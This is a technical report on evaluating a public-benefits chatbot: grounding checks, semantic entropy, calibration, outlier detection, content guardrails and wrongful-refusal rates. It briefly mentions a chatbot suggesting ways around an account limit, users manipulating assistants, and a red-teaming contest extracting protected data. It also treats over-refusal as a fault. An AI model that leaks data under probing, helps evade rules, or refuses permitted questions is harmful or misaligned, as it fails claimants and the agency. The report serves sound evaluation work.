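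Look-ups have a similar weakness. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested ways of detecting invented academic references by searching several databases. Flagging every reference that was missing from any one database wrongly flagged 73% of genuine references. Requiring agreement between databases cut this to 5%, but missed citations that gave the wrong details for real papers. *HALLMARK* also warns that a detector can mistake a database failure for a missing record. If the benefits agency's list of forms is offline, for example, the result should be "not checked".

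### Error rates and cost

Researchers usually report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50% on average. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested small trained detectors and LLM judges on four sets of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o, judging each summary as a whole, did best with an average of 77.4%, while the best small detector averaged 73.5%.

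By November 2026 the best scores on LLM-AggreFact were only a little higher, at about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell GauntletScore, report that it scored 79.51% on 29,320 claims, compared with 79.45% for the best published competitor. The difference is well within the margin of error.

Two models with similar average accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a chatbot vendor, gave the same 495 claims to a cheap decision model called Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same (73.3% and 73.8%), but Jev accepted many more unsupported claims than Astra, which rejected many more supported ones. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested a Qwen model on 6,921 claims and found a pattern of errors much like Astra's.

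| Study | Detector | Unsupported claims missed | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Rosario and Atef | Jev | 23% | 18% |
| Do Rosario and Atef | GPT-6 Astra | 14% | 27% |
| Hobbs and Hinson | GauntletScore | 23% | 18% |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | 14% | 27% |

The studies used different claims, so the table cannot rank detectors from different papers. As a rough guide, a detector misses between one in seven and one in four unsupported claims, and wrongly flags a similar or larger share of supported ones.

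When most claims are supported, those wrong flags soon outnumber the right ones. In the Qwen test, only 40% of the flagged claims were unsupported, and the claims came from answers another detector had already marked as suspect. The researchers also let the flags trigger automatic edits, which changed 83.5% of the suspect answers that human annotators had judged clean.

Prices differ much more than accuracy. At list prices, 1,000 claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. If the benefits assistant's 10,000 daily answers contain five claims each, checking every claim would cost about $2.40 a day with Jev or $447 with Astra. In another test, Do Rosario and Atef sent Astra only the claims that Jev was unsure about, which cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims for about the same balanced accuracy. But sending Astra a similar share of claims at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence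 didn't help identify which claims needed a second check.

Time may matter more than money. AIQMI's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from a Japanese initiative on AI quality, points out that a judge taking 10 seconds per call can make only 8,640 checks a day. The casebook recommends running lightweight rules on every answer and using the judge only on the answers they flag. For the benefits assistant, six judges in parallel could check the 50,000 claims in a day. A 10-second wait is harder to accept if the check has to finish before the user sees the answer.

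There are two reasons to think an agency could do better than these figures. First, some of the "errors" are faults in the benchmarks. Seo and colleagues found that about 7% of their 1,749 examples had the wrong label and another 9% were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, the score of the best model given no worked examples rose from 76 to 86. This increase probably overstates the effect, because people re-examined only examples where at least one model had disagreed with the label.

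Second, detectors improve when they learn from examples of the task. Tamber and colleagues tested o3-mini on a set of deliberately difficult summaries, where it had scored at most 68.8%. It scored 84.0% when it also saw nine other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. *SIRIN* (2026) reports a similar gain from training a small judge, Qwen3-4B, on labelled answers. On question answering, the probability that the judge would rate a random faulty answer as more suspect than a random sound one rose from 76% to 94%. A benefits assistant gets the same questions every day, so its staff could mark the errors in a few answers about each important page, though they would have to mark new answers whenever the page changed.

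Studies disagree on whether it is better to check an answer claim by claim or all at once. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o did better on whole summaries (77.4%) than on separate claims (73.0%), perhaps because a claim can lose its context. But Hobbs and Hinson found the reverse for long news articles with summaries of several sentences. Checking claim by claim, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models caught 21 by judging each summary as a whole. Many of the additional summaries GauntletScore caught had only one wrong detail. A wrong deadline in an otherwise good answer is the same kind of error, so checking claim by claim seems safer for answers about benefits.

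### What a perfect score can hide

Even a perfect detector would compare the answer only with the passages the search returned, so an answer can score 1.0 and still be abnormal in several ways.

The source page may be out of date. If it still lists last year's rate of £80, the check will pass an answer that gives £80 and flag one that gives the correct rate of £84.

The search may also return the wrong page, such as one about a similar benefit, and the model then summarises that page accurately. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that decides whether the document can answer the question before the model writes anything. Small trained models did this about as accurately as GPT-4o and much faster. The agency can also test the search separately by running sample questions for which it knows the right page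 and counting how often that page is among the first five results.

Omissions do not lower the score, because it counts only what the answer contains. If the woman had mentioned a two-month hospital stay, an answer without the exception for hospital patients would still be fully grounded. Leaving out anything difficult can even raise a model's score.

The hardest case is a rule that is real and current but does not apply to the person asking. Majithia and colleagues note that a single GOV.UK page can contain many conditional statements, such as separate rules for people under 18 and people who are not British citizens. If a self-employed man gets the rule for employees, every word may match the page. To catch this, a detector has to work out from what he wrote which conditions he meets. If he has not given enough information, it has to check that the assistant asked for more or stated the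 condition.

### Accuracy, completeness and relevance

The Government Digital Service lists separate criteria for these faults. One of them, factual accuracy, means checking every fact in an answer against GOV.UK as a whole. This check can show that an answer relied on an outdated passage if the live page is correct, but finding an error on the live page requires comparing it with the law.

Factual completeness means that the answer includes all necessary details. To measure it, someone first has to write down the facts that a good answer needs:

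completeness = expected facts in the answer ÷ all expected facts

If the woman in hospital needs four facts (the deadline, its starting date, the hospital exception and how to apply), an answer that leaves out the exception scores 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The rule about critical claims also helps here because the exception matters more to her than how to apply.

Completeness is mainly a measure for test questions, because nobody can write a list of expected facts for each of 10,000 live questions a day. An agency could, however, prepare lists for its most common live questions. The GOV.UK team's testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, generates outputs for a set of questions and compares them with the expected outputs. It tests one component at a time, which helps to show whether a fault came from the search or the model.

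Relevance means that the answer addresses the question. An LLM judge can assess this without a reference answer, but a general instruction may not be enough. The AIQMI casebook describes a chatbot for Japan's tax-free investment accounts, which are limited to one per person. A user asks for help with a comic about someone who tries to get round the limit, and the chatbot suggests several methods. A judge with a standard relevance prompt gave the reply full marks because it did what the user wanted. The judge gave it zero when a second prompt set out the account rules and described unacceptable replies. This is only one example, but it suggests that even a relevance check has to use the service's specification.

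### The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark

CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from the Open Data Institute and its partners, applies several of these measures. Majithia and colleagues, who tested their 11 models on it, built it by collecting 2,781 GOV.UK pages and having a language model write questions and expected answers from them. They based the style of the questions on online forum posts to make them sound natural. Each question has an imagined asker with an age, education, income and region. This produced 22,066 question-and-answer pairs, and three people checked a sample of 100.

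The researchers split each model's answer into claims and had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decide whether the expected answer supported them. They then calculated two figures:

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1

(Precision here describes the claims in one answer, not a detector's flags.) The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Unlike a groundedness score, it penalises an answer that is too short.

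When the models saw no example answers, Claude-4.5-Haiku had the highest mean score, 0.87, and the lowest mean was 0.75. The models rarely declined to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.4%, and the software that detected refusals was wrong about 0.7% of the time.

The Open Data Institute describes some of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate, which could have caused a parent needless trouble and expense. In an answer to a pregnant woman, Qwen3-32B described a maternity grant as available in Scotland, where it is not. It also gave a small charity the standard tax deadline without a follow-up question about the charity's legal form, which determines the correct deadline. A groundedness check could easily miss the last two errors if the search returned the pages for England and for ordinary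 taxpayers.

The average scores are less reliable than these examples. Recall counts supported claims, not the expected facts that the answer covers. An answer that gives three of four expected facts and repeats one in different words has four supported claims, so it gets a perfect score. This may have raised Claude-4.5-Haiku's score. Its mean of 0.87 is possible only if the judge accepted at least 77% of its claims on average, even though it made far more claims than the expected answers contained. Either it repeated itself a lot or the judge was lenient. The researchers found close agreement between the judge and people on a small sample, but Llama 3.1 8B came last among the nine models that Seo and colleagues ranked on their corrected examples.

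The same flaw affects another finding. When given three example answers, six of the 11 models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute concludes that making models more concise reduced their accuracy. But part of the drop may come from the formula, because a shorter answer has fewer supported claims to count towards recall.

The models also answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK. The results are a reason to be cautious about asking a general chatbot about benefits, but they do not show how well a RAG service would perform. An agency could find out by asking its own assistant the same questions. The researchers have also released software that generates similar questions and expected answers from any government website, though any errors on the site will carry over into the expected answers.

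## Signals when there is no reference text

A groundedness check needs a page to compare the answer with. There may be none if the search returned nothing useful or if an assistant for staff answers from the model's training alone. A detector can still check whether the model gives the same answer when the question is repeated, how confident it is, and how much the answer differs from past ones. These signals don't measure whether the answer is true, so a suspicious score is only a reason to check it.

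### Disagreement between repeated answers

A model with little basis for an answer will often give a different one when asked again. Differences in wording don't matter here, because "three months" and "a quarter of a year" are the same deadline. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured variation in meaning. Their method has four steps:

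1. Ask the model the same question several times, with the temperature above zero so that the answers can vary.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate p(c), the probability of each group c. The simplest estimate is the share of the answers that fall into it.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

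Suppose the benefits assistant answers a question about the claim deadline ten times. Eight answers give three months and two give six months:

H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats

Entropy (H) is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. H is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten differ.

The score does not show which group is right. It would still be 0.50 if eight answers gave the wrong deadline and two gave the right one. It also misses any error the model repeats in every answer. If the retrieved page has last year's rate, all ten answers will probably be "£80 a week", and H will be 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

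Repeated sampling can also miss an occasional error by chance. If the model gives the wrong deadline one time in ten, ten samples will all give the right one about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Long answers take more work to compare because two of them can agree on the deadline but disagree on which form to use. For paragraph-length biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then collected three new answers to each question. A benefits answer containing five claims would need at least 15 extra answers.

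### How well disagreement predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, sampling ten answers per question. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. The researchers withheld the background passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. The result therefore applies to models answering from memory and may not hold for a RAG service.

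Later tests have been less favourable. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. A figure below 0.5 means that the wrong answers looked safer than the right ones, which can happen because right answers sometimes vary a little. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so as models improve, a growing share of their errors are the kind this method misses.

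A second model can help catch errors that the first one repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error on trivia and science questions, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But if both models read the same outdated benefits page, they will probably both give the same outdated amount, such as £80 a week.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) of the bank BNY ran a more recent comparison in *From Tokens to Semantics*. On answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62 across seven sets of questions. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced a hallucination, depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.

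Part of this failure came from how Pawar and colleagues grouped answers. They used the similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of testing whether each answer implied the other. Answers with different but similar names or figures can easily end up in the same group. On summaries of financial texts, the standard version scored 0.49 with GPT-5.4, while a version that used degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75. A benefits assistant that alternated between £80 and £84 could get a score of 0 because both answers fell into the same group. Its detector should compare amounts and dates exactly before anything else.

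Grouping can also be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. Some questions also have several right answers. The number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the jurisdiction, and the answer to "How long do I have to claim?" depends on the benefit. If the user has not named a benefit, disagreement among the answers suggests that the assistant should have asked which one.

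### The model's own confidence

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. The usual summary is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Perplexity is 1 if every probability is 1, and rises as the probabilities fall.

Like an average groundedness score, perplexity can hide one bad detail. Suppose 19 tokens in a 20-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and one, the payment rate, has a probability of 0.5. The answer's perplexity is 1.045, compared with 1.010 if the rate were also at 0.99. In a 100-token answer, the same doubtful rate gives a perplexity of only 1.017. Checking the probabilities of the amounts and dates themselves makes more sense. Looking at the other likely tokens at each position also helps. On finance and law questions, Pawar and colleagues raised one detector's AUROC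 from 0.62 to 0.72 by recording the three most likely tokens at each position instead of one.

An answer may have a low probability just because the model could have phrased it differently, for example "weekly" instead of "a week". The probability may also be high just because the model is copying from a page, even an outdated one.

The alternative to using token probabilities is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but the two measures can differ widely. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which tested small open models, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by the token probabilities for the same answers.

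### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Researchers use two main measures:

- Expected calibration error sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.
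- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Lower is better for both calibration error and Brier score. But well-calibrated confidence is not necessarily useful for flagging. In the running example, 98% of the assistant's answers are normal. If it attached "98% confident" to every answer, its calibration error would be 0 and its Brier score about 0.02, both excellent. Yet the percentage would not help anyone find the 200 abnormal answers, because they would have the same score as the other 9,800.

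A model's confidence estimates can be too high overall and still help distinguish the problems it can solve from those it can't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10%. The ranking was still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, but only two of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%.

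An agency that uses confidence scores only to decide which answers to check first can use badly calibrated scores, as long as wrong answers tend to get lower ones. If it shows the scores to the public, they need to be well calibrated. The agency can improve the calibration by grading a sample of answers. If only 80% of the sampled answers marked "95%" are right, it can display 80% instead.

Models have tended to overstate their confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found that their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is a problem for a benefits office, where people with complicated circumstances most need a warning.

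Some newer models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) found median calibration errors of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 when they labelled texts, compared with 0.157 for the decision model Jev.

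Rankings like these can mislead because differences in accuracy distort comparisons of calibration between models (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, 2026). Good calibration on one task also may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several models on reading charts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done so well on *ConfidenceBench*, stated an average confidence of 97.8% but was right only 84.3% of the time.

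Sánchez also had six models search a folder of financial documents, which is closer to what a benefits assistant does. On questions that needed five linked look-ups in a folder with many irrelevant files, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. If that holds for benefits questions, stated confidence would be least useful for claims that depend on several rules.

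RAG adds another source of error because the search may return the wrong page. *NOVA* (2026) points out that a RAG system's confidence also has to reflect this uncertainty. The agency has to measure calibration on its own service, with its own questions and search index.

### Distance from past answers

The third signal is how much an answer differs from those the service gave before. Software turns each answer in the baseline into an embedding. Texts with similar meanings usually have embeddings that are close together, so the software can measure how far a new answer is from the old ones. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the software flags the answer as an outlier.

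The nearest-neighbour method measures how far a new answer is from the closest baseline answer. Using the tenth closest instead, for example, reduces the influence of a single odd answer in the baseline. *ReMaD* (2026) notes that comparing each new case with many individual past cases can take a lot of computation. This should be manageable for a RAG service, which already runs a similar search on every question.

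The Mahalanobis method compares the new answer with the average of the baseline:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the baseline varies in each direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that embeddings have two independent dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An answer 2 units from the average in the first dimension has a distance of 1, while an answer 2 units away in the second has a distance of 4, because baseline answers rarely vary that much in the second dimension.

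This method is quick but assumes that normal answers form one cloud around the average. Answers from a benefits office are more likely to form many clusters, one for each topic, and an invented grant could fall in the empty space between them. The embedding of a text is also often the average of its token embeddings. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that unusual and ordinary texts can have the same average, so the distance cannot separate them. An invented form number in a long and otherwise ordinary answer may barely move that average.

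The same methods work on questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) uses them to find questions outside a RAG system's subject, so that the system can decline to answer. Distance may be more useful for checking questions than for checking answers, because an unusual question often means that the index has no suitable page, while an unusual answer may be correct for someone whose circumstances are unusual.

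### False flags from new policies and minority languages

Suppose the government introduces a winter heating grant, and 500 of the 10,000 questions the benefits assistant answers on the first day are about it. The baseline contains nothing about the grant, so the detector may flag all 500 answers even if every one is correct. If the cut-off normally flags 1% of answers, it will also flag about 95 of the other 9,500. Staff would have about six times the usual number to check, on a day when they are probably already busy.

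A change to an existing rate has the opposite effect, because the detector can barely tell the old answer from the new one.

Before a new policy launches, the agency can generate answers to likely questions about it, have someone check them, and add the correct ones to the baseline. Adding live answers automatically would also stop the flags on answers about the policy, but any error in the added answers would then count as normal.

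Answers in minority languages cause a more lasting problem. Suppose the baseline has 100,000 answers, of which 200 are in Bengali and cover 100 topics. A new Bengali answer about deadlines has about two close neighbours. Its tenth-nearest neighbour will be about something else or in another language, so it will be far away even if the new answer is correct. An English answer on the same topic may have hundreds of close neighbours. If the service blocks or delays flagged answers, Bengali speakers will get slower help for no good reason. When the detector measures questions, people who write in broken English can face the same problem.

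Embedding models that place translations close together should reduce the gap, but the agency would have to test this for each language. It could also keep a separate baseline and cut-off for each one and compare how often reviewers confirm the flags. If they confirm 30% of English flags but only 2% of Bengali ones, the Bengali cut-off is probably too strict.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three other detectors on questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu: semantic entropy, another consistency check, and a classifier that uses the model's internal activations. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training data, but the detectors' performance often fell several times less. However, classifiers trained only on English examples worked poorly in the other languages. Training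 on examples from all the languages reduced the problem, so an agency that wants a detector for Bengali answers should have Bengali speakers grade some of those answers for training.

### Cost and access

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same answers, five of which are shown in the table. The AUROC figures are for RAG answers from four open models, which are much smaller than the best commercial ones. The times are for up to 100 answers from the smallest model on one graphics processor, averaged over four other sets of questions.

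| Signal | What the detector needs | AUROC on RAG answers | Seconds per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | 0.60–0.68 | 11 |
| Contradictions between repeated answers | Text only | 0.61–0.71 | 441 |
| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities, or text only in its simpler form | 0.51–0.61 | 444 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.62–0.74 | 4.5 |
| Classifier trained on internal activations (SAPLMA) | Access to the model's internals | 0.70–0.78 | 4.6 |

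The benchmark sets which direction of each score counts as suspicious after the test, so no detector can fall below 0.5 and figures close to 0.5 mean very little. Semantic entropy therefore did poorly on the kind of service that governments mostly run, and it took about 100 times as long as perplexity. At that rate, checking a day's 10,000 answers would take more than 12 hours with semantic entropy and under eight minutes with perplexity.

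Most of the extra computing goes to generating additional answers. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that a perplexity check takes 1.1 times the total computing of an ordinary answer, and a check with ten samples takes ten times. An agency can limit this by running the repeated-answer check as a scheduled test instead of on live answers. Ten answers to each of the 500 most common questions come to 5,000 answers, equal to half a day's normal traffic. Rewording the questions would also show whether the search returns different pages for different wordings.

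A government that buys a closed model through an interface cannot use the most accurate signal in the table or the grounding probes described earlier, because the vendor does not expose the model's internal activations. Access to token probabilities depends on the vendor. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that commercial interfaces often restrict it, and Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates per token from the GPT-5.4 interface but received only one. Stated confidence, repeated answers and distance from past answers remain available because they need only text, and a separate model can produce the embeddings used to measure distance.

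A separate open model can also read the closed model's answers and compute token probabilities for them. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these measure the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's. That difference can help detect repeated errors. Tan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B read the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, and trained a classifier on Llama's activations. It detected Qwen's repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on Qwen's own activations. An agency could do the same without access to the closed model's internals, but it would need graded answers for training and a computer powerful enough to run the second model.

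An agency that plans to use token probabilities should require them in the tender and specify how many candidates per token the interface must return. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before removing them, since a detector that depends on them would stop working the same day.

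## Checking for forbidden content, scope and wrongful refusal

An answer can be accurate and well sourced and still break the specification. The benefits assistant might correctly state a claimant's home address, praise the minister who raised the payment, or write a competent poem. An agency needs to check what an answer contains or does, whatever its accuracy. These checks also block some proper answers, so the agency has to measure wrongful refusals too.

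### Detectors and where they run

Most of these checks use three kinds of detector. A pattern rule searches for fixed forms, such as digits laid out like a card number, and returns each match and its position. A trained classifier returns a probability or a severity level for each category of content. An LLM judge applies a written rule and returns a verdict.

An agency that wants to remove one detail and keep the rest of the answer needs to know where that detail is in the text. Umbraco's *Managing guardrails*, a manual for web publishing software, lists three actions: block the text, redact part of it, or let it through and log a warning. Only pattern rules can redact, because a judge cannot locate the problem in the text. If an agency sets a judge to redact anyway, the software lets the text through and logs a warning, so home addresses the agency meant to redact would be published.

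Checking the question before the search saves computing, can direct the person elsewhere at once, and can keep a card number from reaching the model. But this check can only predict what the answer will contain. "How do I appeal?" is harmless, yet the answer might include a real claimant's name from a sample letter in the index. Only a check on the answer would catch that, and it adds a delay because a judge normally needs the complete text.

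Some users deliberately word a question to make the assistant break its rules. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, checks questions for such manipulation, and checks both questions and answers for toxic content and personal data. Checking answers is a useful backstop against such attempts because it doesn't depend on why the answer went wrong.

Every added check adds errors. If five checks each wrongly stop 1% of proper exchanges, and their errors are independent, 4.9% of people with a proper question get no answer. Putting all the rules into one judge call is cheaper and faster, but *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for GOV.UK Chat, describes separate calls as more transparent and flexible.

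### Abusive and dangerous content

Trained classifiers are the usual tool for detecting this content. Microsoft's, for example, rate the severity of harmful text in both questions and answers, so a customer can treat a mild insult differently from a threat.

The main difficulty is distinguishing legitimate discussion of a subject from its misuse. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, a set of checks for business software, defines its categories by what they forbid and what they allow. Under toxic content, an answer should not incite violence but can discuss its effects for educational purposes. A benefits office needs the same distinction. A woman who writes "My husband has threatened to kill me, can I claim on my own?" is asking a legitimate question that mentions violence, and a good answer may have to mention it too. A classifier trained on general internet text could flag both the question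 and the answer, so the agency should list such cases as normal in the specification.

### Personal data

Pattern rules need little computing power, but they miss people identified by description rather than by number, such as "the only baker in the village who claims". They also flag the agency's own helpline number unless someone lists it as an exception. A classifier or judge can recognise names but may not distinguish a minister's name from a claimant's. Some personal data is harmless in context, as when the assistant repeats a user's date of birth to work out a pension date. GOV.UK Chat is strict about personal data and aims to withhold any answer in which it detects some, according to the *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions*.

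Instructing a model not to reveal protected data is a weak defence. Singapore's IMDA, which regulates media and digital technology, ran a contest in which testers tried to extract such data from simulated applications. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that simple techniques could succeed and that the applications may not protect data reliably because their output is probabilistic. The safest course for a benefits assistant that only explains rules is to leave case files out of its index.

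Checking can also expose personal data to more people. When Microsoft's classifiers flag a message on its Azure OpenAI service, an automated system may review it, and in some cases an authorised employee may read it. Customers with sensitive data can apply to opt out of human review. Japan's DS-920 guideline suggests that messages from the public should normally be used only to answer them, so a ministry would have to settle whether this kind of review is acceptable before signing a contract.

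### Party-political partiality

An LLM judge suits this criterion best, because partiality rarely depends on a single word. It can check an answer for praise or blame of a party, a politician or a disputed policy, and return a verdict with the offending sentence. But the judge may itself be biased. One test is to swap the party names in an answer and see whether the verdict changes.

Official pages are a less obvious source of partisan language. A ministry's page might describe the new £84 rate as "the biggest boost to families in a generation". An assistant that repeats the phrase is being partisan, even though its answer is fully grounded in the source. The specification could require the assistant to give the rate and the date and leave out the praise.

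An assistant can also show partiality in what it refuses. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) tested for this with left-leaning and right-leaning requests on divisive American issues, worded so that a grader could easily tell whether the model had complied. An agency could pair "Why should the payment go up?" with "Why should the payment be cut?" and require the assistant to treat both the same way.

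デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 lists departures from political neutrality among the risks of using generative AI in policy work, yet no requirement in its procurement checklist is specifically about neutrality. The closest requirement covers harmful bias, including bias against people for their political beliefs. One suggested measure for meeting it is to use several models, because models may differ in ideological bias.

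### Personal advice

Early systems avoided whole subjects. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes a classifier that detected topics such as politics, religion and medical advice, and triggered a stock reply if either the user or the chatbot raised one. This method is too broad for a benefits office, where any disability claim involves a medical condition.

A narrower detector has to separate information from advice, which can look similar. "You can claim if you stopped work because of illness" states a rule, while "You should stop work so that you can claim" is advice that could lead someone to lose a job. Training a classifier to tell them apart requires many examples, which a new service doesn't have. *Backprompting* (2025) addresses this shortage for health advice by generating artificial text that resembles a live system's output.

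A stricter rule here can conflict with the completeness criterion. A detector that flags every sentence about the user's own circumstances would block an answer telling a hospital patient that the exception for late claims may apply to her. The specification therefore has to define what the assistant may say about a user's case. For example, it could allow the assistant to apply a published rule to facts the user has given, but not to recommend a choice or promise a payment.

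### Topics outside the remit

An off-topic detector compares a question with a description of the service. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, had GPT-4o invent such descriptions, each with questions that fitted it and questions that did not. They trained small models on these pairs of descriptions and questions to estimate the probability that a question was off topic, then tested several methods on about 17,000 more pairs.

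| Method | Off-topic questions caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embeddings | 42% | 97% |
| Small model without special training | 93% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 99% | 95% |
| Small model trained on the invented pairs | 99% | 99% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would work in a real service, because Chua and colleagues used equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic questions, whereas most people who open a benefits assistant ask about benefits. With an even split, the judge's 95% implies that it flagged about 5% of on-topic questions, so in a service where nearly every question is on-topic, most of its flags would be wrong. The test questions were also artificial and mainly in English. A detector also can't tell the topic of a short follow-up such as "And for my son?" unless it reads the previous message.

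*Fence* (2026) describes checking both the question and the answer against a topic definition written for the service. Checking the answer helps when the question is in scope but the reply goes out of scope, for instance by moving from sick pay to treatment for back pain.

Other questions are on topic, but the index cannot answer them. In *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures handles off-topic and unanswerable questions separately. A small model call turns away sales pitches and job applications before the search. Later, the main model's instructions require it to say when the retrieved passages are insufficient. Models have been poor at that second task. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on flawed source material. When several documents were involved, the models decided correctly whether to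 refuse less than half the time. Larger models and longer reasoning did not help, but training appeared to offer a way to improve.

### Refusal as a fault

A refusal looks safe in a log, but the person who asked still has no answer. If the specification says that the assistant should have answered, the refusal is abnormal. Two rates describe the errors:

wrongful refusal rate = proper questions refused ÷ all proper questions

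wrongful answer rate = questions answered that the assistant should have refused ÷ all questions it should have refused

Suppose the agency tests a detector on 1,000 questions the assistant should answer and 100 it should refuse. The detector gives each question a score from 0 to 1, and the assistant refuses if the score reaches the cut-off. The results are invented.

| Cut-off | Proper questions refused | Improper questions answered |
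|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 0.7 | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| 0.5 | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |

Tightening the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 halves the wrongful answer rate and quadruples the wrongful refusal rate. In live use, the assistant would turn away almost 600 more people a day. That might be justified to keep bank details private, but probably not to stop the assistant from writing poems.

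Safety training, like tightening a filter, can increase wrongful refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that a model trained to reject more harmful requests may also reject harmless ones that resemble them, such as the programming question "How to kill a python process".

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. The judge in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, full compliance and safe partial compliance. Its definition of refusal includes replies that suggest an alternative without addressing the request. By that standard, "Please call the helpline" is a refusal, and a wrongful one if the index contained the answer.

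The same paper merges both kinds of error on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts:

combined error = (250/450 × share of harmless prompts refused) + (200/450 × share of harmful prompts answered)

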